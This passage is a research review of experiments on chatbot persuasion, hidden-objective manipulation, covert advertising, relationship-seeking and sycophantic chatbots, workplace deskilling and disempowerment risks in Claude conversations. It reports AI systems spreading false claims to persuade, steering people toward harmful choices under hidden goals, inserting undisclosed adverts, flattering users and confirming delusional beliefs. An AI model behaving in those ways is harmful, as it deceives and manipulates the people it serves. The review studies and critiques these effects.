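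The study shows that chatbots can persuade people on political issues. It also shows that optimising them for persuasion can produce more misinformation, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Giving people relevant facts is rational persuasion, but the study did not set out to separate the effect of true claims from that of false ones.

### AI against expert human persuaders

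Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who had strong reasons to do well. In the first three of their four experiments, a person in the UK discussed one of ten policies with a human or a chatbot, without being told which. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people, compared with a chat about something other than politics:

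| Persuader | Average effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. Forty-three of them received about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

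The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Its messages went from about 294 words, written in under a second, to about 55 words every 92 seconds, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims helped too. Participants seemed largely unable to tell false claims from accurate ones, because the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up.

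On this evidence, counting claims would be a better proxy for efficacy than counting manipulative cues. But the evidence covers only 13 groups, and the slower AI differed in length and speed as well as in number of claims. More importantly, counting claims does not measure whether the persuasion is manipulative. A developer would also have to check the claims for accuracy, and could still miss a misleading selection of true claims.

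A measure that predicts beliefs may also fail to predict behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on beliefs and behaviour were uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. They therefore ran a fourth experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

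Participants donated real money, which is evidence of persuasion but not of harm. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and many people would be glad to have given 21 pence to a children's charity.

### Hidden objectives and covert adverts

Sabour and colleagues tested manipulation more directly by instructing GPT-4o to steer people towards options designed to be bad for them. Some of their 233 participants considered the purchases described earlier, and others emotional problems such as criticism at work or a conflict with a close friend. For each problem, one option was to deal with it actively, and the other three were to avoid it, vent about it or blame oneself.

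People switched to a harmful way of coping in about 42% of cases after talking to a chatbot with a hidden objective, compared with 13% after talking to a neutral assistant. This difference may overstate the effect of the manipulation, since the neutral assistant was trying to help and may have talked some people out of bad choices. A third group with no assistant would have separated the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice.

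Some participants talked to a version of the chatbot that also had a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. They chose harmful options about as often as those whose chatbot had only the hidden objective. In the purchasing scenarios, 29% of them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot had no list. With only about 40 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

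This result resembles Google DeepMind's finding that instructions to use manipulative cues often made little difference. The version without the list of tactics could still invent its own, so the result doesn't show that tactics are useless. Both versions also had the participant's scores on a personality test and instructions to consider that person's vulnerabilities. A developer who searched a chatbot's instructions for known manipulation tactics would miss a system that had been given only a harmful goal.

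Advertising is a likely source of such goals. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment with three versions of a chatbot: one without adverts, one that worked personalised adverts into its answers without saying so, and one that labelled them. When somebody asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, a version with adverts might recommend a particular calorie-counting app. The researchers told participants that the study was about chatbot personalities and revealed its real purpose at the end.

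Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, two of the researchers, describe the results of the 179-person study in an article republished by Inside Retail. About half of the participants who received adverts said they had not noticed any advertising language, apparently including people whose chatbot had labelled it. The adverts made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, but many participants preferred the answers with adverts and found them friendlier and more helpful.

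As in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the hidden promotion is good evidence of process harm. The evidence of efficacy is weaker. Tang and Shin say the adverts influenced people's choices, but their evidence is that many participants reported being influenced, and some of them might have made the same choices anyway. The book experiment is more convincing about efficacy because it recorded which books people chose.

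User satisfaction is therefore a poor proxy for either kind of harm, as Sabour and colleagues' results also suggest. A company that compared ratings of the chatbots with and without adverts might conclude that the adverts improved its product.

### Low stakes and willing participants

Participants in these experiments could lose at most a few pounds, and often nothing. People may be easier to persuade about an invented supplement than about medicine they depend on, so the results could overstate how easily people are influenced. They could also understate it, since Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might be easier to manipulate.

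Participants were also paid for their attention. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give a political campaign that much time. Google DeepMind's participants could not leave the browser window during the study, so they could not easily check what the chatbot told them. Outside an experiment, people can look things up or ask a friend, though those who already trust a chatbot may not bother.

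These conditions probably make the experiments a better measure of what a chatbot can do than of what usually happens. The experiments may still underestimate some risks, because participants can't form in a few minutes the kind of relationship that someone has with a chatbot after confiding in it for a year.

### How long the effects last and whether they spread

Google DeepMind and Sabour's team measured beliefs and choices only immediately after the conversation. Researchers in the two political persuasion studies followed up with some participants later. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month.

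The later study recontacted participants after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes to the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

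The immediate change in belief was therefore a poor guide to the size of the lasting effect, although it was a correct sign that AI would remain more persuasive than people. A short-lived effect can still do permanent damage if someone votes or signs a contract before it fades. Repeated conversations might also make the effect last longer, but these experiments didn't test that.

There is even less evidence on whether the effects spread between people. If a chatbot persuades a man to distrust a vaccine, he may persuade his family, or they may talk him out of it. Experiments that randomly assign individuals and record only their answers miss both possibilities. Researchers could randomly assign whole households or workplaces, rather than individuals, and also question members who never used the chatbot. They would need many more participants, though, because people who live or work together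 already tend to influence one another.

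## Trials that follow people for weeks

The long follow-ups in the persuasion studies measured how quickly the effect of one conversation faded. If someone talks to a chatbot every day, the effect might build up, level off or wear out. Researchers can test this with a longitudinal trial, in which they randomly assign people to different chatbots and measure the effects repeatedly over weeks.

### What repeated sessions add

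People often respond less to something the more they encounter it (habituation). A chatbot that seems charming at first may be tiresome three weeks later, so a one-day test would exaggerate its appeal. Other effects take time to appear. People are unlikely to miss a chatbot they have used once, and they can form a habit of asking it for advice only after asking it several times.

Dropout can distort these measurements. Suppose half of 100 participants rate a chatbot at 80 and the other half at 40, for an average of 60. If 20 of the people who rated it 40 leave, the average rises to 65, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers therefore check whether more people leave one group than another. Paying people to stay reduces dropout, but it also keeps them talking to a chatbot they might otherwise have stopped using.

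### Changing how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, confide in the user and show a personal interest in them.

They controlled this behaviour by changing the internal workings of Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta has released for anyone to download. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. Kirk and colleagues used pairs of warm and distant replies to train another list, called a steering vector, and added a multiple of it at one layer:

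*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the model's own list of numbers, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. A dose of 1 adds the whole vector and makes the chatbot warmer, −1 subtracts it and makes the chatbot colder, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and its replies stayed coherent.

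The month-long trial used steered chatbots. A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been easier to produce, but participants could have talked the chatbot out of following it. When simulated users asked chatbots to change their style midway through a conversation, those following written instructions shifted by about four points on a 10-point scale, while steered chatbots shifted by less than 0.25.

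In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomised the dose, whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session, 91% finished, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

In a separate trial, Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 people a single session and questioned them again about a month later. They did not randomise people between the two trials, so comparing one session with a month of sessions gives weaker evidence than comparing doses.

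### Liking falls while attachment rises

The table compares people in the four-week trial who had a warmer chatbot (a positive dose) with those who had a colder one (a negative dose). All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference, warmer minus colder | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
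| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster at higher doses |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster at higher doses |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |

A one-day test of these chatbots would have correctly shown that people found the warmer ones more engaging, but the difference would have been nearly three times as large as after 20 sessions. By then, people had grown tired of the warm chatbots and come to like the cold ones more. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from single interactions, when warmth is most appealing.

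Other effects grew. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, and this gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts more than doubled. An early measurement would have overestimated one effect and underestimated the others, so no single correction can turn a first-session result into a forecast.

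Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They argue that attachment to warm chatbots kept growing as enjoyment declined. However, the rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been a reaction to that loss rather than the result of a month of growing attachment. Withdrawing the chatbot from different people at different times, as in the staggered trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose, would help to separate the two explanations.

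The researchers also looked at individuals. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at the end of each week tended to rise while their liking fell. Using the difference in risk between warm and cold chatbots, they calculated a "number needed to harm":

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with a warm chatbot − share affected with a cold one)

The result was 23, meaning that warm chatbots put about 4 more people in every 100 into this group. For warm chatbots that discussed emotions, compared with cold ones that discussed policy, the number was 11, or about 9 more people in every 100. But "harm" is a strong word for this pattern, because the main classification used only the direction of each trend, not its size. A person could count as showing signs of dependency after getting slightly sadder and slightly less keen.

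### What a dose-response curve adds

A trial that compares one warm chatbot with one cold one can show that the choice between them matters. If the trial includes several levels of warmth, researchers can also check whether the outcome rises or falls with each level. A consistent pattern is less likely to be a fluke and gives a better idea of what to change in the product.

The curve can also reveal effects that a single comparison would miss. Suppose people's average attachment is 40 with an unsteered chatbot, 48 at half the maximum dose and 41 at the maximum. A trial of only the first and last would find a difference of one point and might conclude that warmth hardly matters. The real results had a similar shape, with attachment, engagement and interest in future AI companionship all highest at a dose of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves whose central part was:

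outcome = *a* + *bλ* + *cλ*² + *dλ*³

For attachment, *b* was positive and *c* and *d* were negative, so the curve rises and then bends down. The peak's exact position is uncertain because a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any pattern across five doses, and nobody in the trial had a dose between 0.5 and 1.

The position matters because ordinary products may be close to it. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at a dose of 0.28. If the curve also applies to those models, making them slightly more relationship-seeking would increase attachment, but a large increase might put people off.

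A dose-response curve can't separate the effects of two behaviours that rise together. On standard tests, the steered model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. Some of the attachment that the researchers attribute to warmth may therefore come from sycophancy. A second steering vector that held sycophancy constant would help test this.

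The curve for one behavioural measure was less clear. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which fits with growing attachment. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, so the choice is a doubtful proxy for affection.

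### Wellbeing and heavy use

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trials also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. Right after a conversation, warm chatbots improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than cold ones did on a 100-point scale, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups had the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and their social health did not differ significantly.

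This null result is fairly informative because the interval rules out all but a very small average effect on emotional health. It doesn't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people, or effects that take longer than a month to appear. The trial also compared warm chatbots with cold ones, not with having no chatbot. For now, greater attachment is a warning sign that has not been followed by a measurable loss of wellbeing.

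People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. However, compared with people in the single-session trial, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better, but this explanation depends on the comparison between trials, which they didn't randomise.

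Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran another four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, with nearly 1,000 people. They randomised whether ChatGPT communicated by text or voice and what kinds of topics people discussed. These differences had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on these measures.

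The second finding is only a correlation, because participants chose how much extra time to spend. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would need to randomise the amount of use, for instance by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for half an hour.

### Sycophantic advice after one conversation and after three weeks

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the immediate effects of sycophantic advice. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict described on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that sided with either the writer or the readers. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

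On a seven-point scale, people who got sycophantic advice felt more in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 in the real ones. They were less willing to repair the relationship, such as by apologising, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. The drop in willingness was about a third as large when people discussed their own lives, so the imagined conflicts would have been a poor guide to its size. People also rated the sycophantic advice as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again reported that a single interaction made people less willing to repair a conflict.

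In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of research to three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters where supporting the user's plans could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

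Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. They preferred people, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so an early measurement would have predicted the later one well.

In an exploratory analysis, people with the sycophantic chatbot also reported less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. Of the study's four main outcomes, only the preference for advice changed significantly, while intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people, and rating oneself above average did not. The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so it provides no comparison for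 the weekly ratings.

These results don't settle whether the effect Cheng and colleagues found would last. Ibrahim and colleagues concentrated on where people seek advice and how they feel about their relationships, rather than on their willingness to apologise. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than those who talked to a neutral one.

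The choice of comparison may explain why the two teams' results differ. In their imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with replies that sided with readers who thought the person was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot took no side. Some of the earlier effect may therefore have come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than sycophancy making them less willing. The three-week trial fits this explanation, because people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than people who used the neutral one.

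The trials also had different results on habituation. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over three weeks, while in Kirk and colleagues' trial this feeling declined, especially with warm chatbots. The teams used different models, questions and topics, and they studied different behaviors, agreeing with users in one trial and seeking a relationship with them in the other. A developer therefore can't assume that the pattern in one product will hold in another.

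Ibrahim and colleagues measured the effect only while people were still using the chatbot. The effect might disappear within days of stopping, or it might persist if people have lost the habit of confiding in friends.

### Google researchers' proposal for long-term measurement

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from a team led by Google researchers, calls for language model researchers to take on more of this kind of study. It asks for measures of how people's behaviour changes, records of conversations that span long periods, and training methods that take slow harms into account. It proposes treating a chatbot as an intervention, much like a drug, and measuring its effects on people.

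They recommend combining several kinds of evidence because each has different weaknesses. Randomised trials can identify causes but usually last only weeks, and people who know that researchers are reading their messages may behave differently. Records of ordinary use show more natural behaviour, but other events in users' lives can confuse the results. Simulations such as the 30-day study of companion chatbots put nobody at risk but can become unrealistic over long periods.

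Long records can capture timing. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times. Ten mentions in a single conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, while one a week for ten weeks could be a sign of a worsening condition. A system that only counted mentions would treat the two cases alike.

Researchers can train a model to estimate, from what a person writes, how they would score on a questionnaire about a psychological state such as loneliness. Unless such estimates are properly validated, Mitchell and colleagues consider them weak approximations that apply only in a particular context. A person who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely, and the signs used to make the estimate may be specific to Western cultures.

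This caution conflicts with another part of the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using, as training feedback for models, psychological signs in users' messages, including signs of deskilling. If those signs are weak approximations, a model could learn to make users sound less dependent without making them less dependent. Using the estimates to choose which users to invite to a proper test would be safer, because a wrong estimate would waste a little time instead of shaping the model.

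### Testing skills over several weeks

These trials are mostly about attachment, wellbeing and relationships. Mitchell and colleagues give five examples of controlled studies lasting three to twelve weeks, and describe none of them as measuring a skill. The Turkish classroom experiment had four sessions, but its exams tested what pupils had just practised, not what they could still do weeks later.

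The methods in this section could be adapted to measure loss of skills. Researchers could assign pupils to one of five versions of a tutoring chatbot for a school term, varying how often it gives away answers, from never to always. Unassisted tests at the start and end of the term, and again a month after the chatbot is removed, would show whether any loss is greater when the chatbot gives away more answers and whether pupils recover.

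A test without AI is also practice, so testing skills every week might prevent the decline that researchers are looking for. Weekly questions about mood mostly avoid this problem. To deal with it, researchers could test some pupils every week and others only at the end. If the pupils tested weekly did better in the final test, short periods of work without AI might be an easy way to protect the skill.

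## Evidence from workplaces, usage records and surveys

Many people use AI at work every day for months or years, much longer than participants use it in most trials, so researchers can observe slow changes in workplaces that a four-week study would miss. But employers rarely decide at random who gets a tool or when, so it is harder to tell what caused a change.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

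The best-known evidence of deskilling at work comes from a Polish study of colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four centres that introduced an AI polyp detector at the end of 2021. As part of a larger trial, the detector then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the study could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the detector arrived and the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 procedures with the detector in place, to give doctors time to get used to it.

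The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the AI detector was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true change could be small. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

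Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per procedure). Advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter of the same title, offer a milder explanation, skill reallocation. Doctors may practise spotting growths less because the software does it reliably, and pay more attention to other tasks, such as inspecting the whole bowel wall. This shift isn't harmful in itself, but patients could still be harmed if their doctor misses a growth when working without AI.

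In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI. They take this to mean that the doctors were waiting for the software to mark polyps instead of searching for them. If so, eye movements might be an early sign of deskilling, though the finding is about doctors working with the AI on.

### Other explanations for the decline

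The centres also got busier soon after they started using AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have missed growths because they were tired or rushed. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check this.

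Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they didn't know why 37% of patients had come for a colonoscopy. If the extra patients from the waiting lists were healthier, doctors would have found fewer adenomas without getting worse at finding them.

The results with AI make this more plausible. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, no better than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same detector raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the earlier rate to about 34%. Either the doctors had got so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it, or these patients had fewer adenomas to find.

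Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, but by only about 1 and 4 points at the two centres that started at 22% and 23%.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. A change in habits or effort seems more likely in that time, and would probably be easier to reverse. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two of his colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

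### Whether the decline appears elsewhere

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues comes closest to replicating that study. Thirteen endoscopists did colonoscopies before they had an AI detector, while they used one, and after the researchers took it away. The table compares the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one growth, defined as an adenoma in the Polish study and a polyp of at least five millimetres in the Norwegian trial.

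| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so the trial doesn't rule out a decline almost as large as the one in Poland. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

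When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. The doctors may have improved through ordinary practice in that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

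If the Polish decline is real, it may be an example of the bias Wang and Baiocchi describe, in which deskilling makes AI look more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues argue that earlier randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit for this reason.

### Outages in customer support

When an AI tool breaks down, researchers can measure how well its users work without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) used such outages in *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large software company. The company gradually introduced a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during live chats, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

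Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Those who had used it for their first two months did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. If these gains came only from copying suggestions, they should have disappeared whenever the suggestions stopped, and if agents had also lost skill, they should then have been slower than before they had the tool.

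The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. One happened in September 2020, when an engineer's test crashed the system. Some outages affected only agents who logged in after a crash, or those using a particular server, so who lost the tool was largely a matter of luck.

An outage is a good natural experiment if its timing is unrelated to the difficulty of the work or the people doing it. In ordinary use, agents might ignore the tool when a problem is easy, which would make their unassisted work look better than it is. During an outage, they can't choose when to use it. But if the system tended to crash at busy times, researchers could mistake the effect of the rush for the effect of losing the tool.

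A planned withdrawal, like the one in Norway, can last much longer, so researchers can see whether people recover a lost skill. However, people may prepare for it. An employer may also withdraw a tool because it was working badly, in which case its users' experience is a poor guide to the effects of a good tool.

During outages, agents' chats were about 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the tool. Agents who lost the tool after three months were much faster than they had originally been, but those who lost it after one month were not. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved rapidly, while those who had often ignored them did not improve. These results are consistent with agents having learned from the suggestions.

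The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. When the tool was working, chats were only about 10% to 15% shorter than before, and it would be odd if agents were faster without help than with it. The chats during outages may have been easier. Agents also improve with practice, and those who never had the tool went from resolving about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 over eight to ten months. The result depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the tool from the effect of experience.

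Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long chats lasted during outages, not whether agents solved the customer's problem, so they could not distinguish agents who had learned to diagnose faults from those who had learned to end conversations quickly.

### Why doctors and support staff may differ

The agents who gained most were new or less skilled, whereas the Polish doctors were experts. The tool may have passed on the methods of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. Problem resolution and customer satisfaction fell slightly among the most skilled agents after they got the tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, had a similar result. AI improved customers' ratings of weaker agents, but the top fifth got lower ratings and more repeat contacts. These declines happened while agents had the tool,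 so they don't show that anyone lost skill.

The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot were also learners and did worse without it, so being a beginner isn't enough to explain the difference. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that feedback matters. A support agent who uses a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use that in the next chat, while a pupil who copies a solution skips the practice. Tsipursky presents this as a hypothesis, since neither study tested it.

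The same idea could apply to colonoscopy. A doctor who overlooks a growth usually gets no immediate sign of the mistake. The detector also shows where a growth is but not how to search for one, whereas a suggested reply is a complete example of what to write.

The studies also measured different things, so the Polish doctors may have become faster, and the support agents less accurate, without either study detecting it. A fair comparison would measure both speed and quality, in beginners and experts, with and without the tool.

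### A year with cancer-treatment planners

Workplace records usually score performance only at the start and end of a period. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what happens in between by following the first year of an AI system for planning radiotherapy at a five-site North American hospital group. Planners have to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The system proposed a dose plan, which clinicians could review and change.

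The 42 participants included 15 cancer doctors, 12 medical physicists, 7 specialists who design treatment plans, and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, 5 workshops, and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

At first, planning with the AI system was 15% faster, the plans improved on standard measures, and clinicians felt more confident. After a few months, some became uneasy. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another participant accepted a suggestion without knowing why the AI had made it.

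Ehsan and colleagues call such early changes asymptomatic because they don't show up in ordinary performance figures. They conclude that these changes later became lasting harms, including a loss of manual skill and professional identity. Some clinicians feared becoming bystanders in their own practice.

The study provides detailed evidence of how clinicians experienced the change, but weaker evidence that they lost skill. Interviews and think-aloud sessions can show that clinicians are checking less, but not how well they would plan a treatment by themselves. Many participants initially expected AI to sideline or replace them, which may have made them more alert to harm. When they raised concerns, the researchers added a feature showing who had made each earlier decision and why, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had intervened.

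Its most useful contribution to measurement may be the early signs it suggests. A hospital could use software records to track how quickly clinicians approve plans and how often they change them. It could also occasionally ask clinicians to explain why a plan is suitable before showing them the AI's reasons.

Clinicians may approve plans faster because they have stopped checking them, or because the plans are good. The 15% saving in time was also one of the system's main benefits. Planting errors in some plans would help to tell the two explanations apart. Clinicians who get faster with sound plans but still stop at faulty ones have probably learned when to trust the system, while those who approve both equally fast have probably stopped checking.

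The customer-support study shows why it would be risky to treat frequent acceptance of suggestions as a warning sign in every case. Agents used about 38% of the suggestions on average, and the share rose over time among those who were reluctant at first. Agents who accepted more suggestions early on also seemed to learn the most. But the most skilled agents increased their acceptance as fast as everyone else, even though the tool slightly reduced the quality of their work. The same acceptance rate may therefore reflect learning in a beginner but reduced effort in an expert.

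### Risky conversations with Claude

AI companies can look for warning signs in far more conversations than any workplace study could observe. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, used language models to screen, classify and summarise the conversations without revealing individual users' messages.

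They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person's beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely contains enough information to establish any of these. They therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, rating each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe:

| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Example of a severe case |
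|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to a false belief | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user does this in many areas of life |

Disempowerment, as Sharma and colleagues define it, covers more than manipulation. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied the exact words and told them how many hours to wait before replying. The users had asked for this, so Claude didn't need to pressure or deceive them. The study also doesn't measure deskilling. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately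 or act on their values.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. If there were 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. An overall average would hide this difference, because software accounts for about 40% of use.

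Claude endorsed users' existing beliefs more often than it invented something false. In some conversations, it treated technical glitches and other everyday events as proof that somebody was persecuting the user. Users typically sought this confirmation and built on it, so the conversations became more extreme. This supports using sycophancy as a warning sign, though it doesn't show how many users would have held the same beliefs anyway.

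The researchers also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable (for example, in a mental health crisis). About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these circumstances were more severe. However, the same kind of model rated both, so some of the link could come from how it rates emotional conversations.

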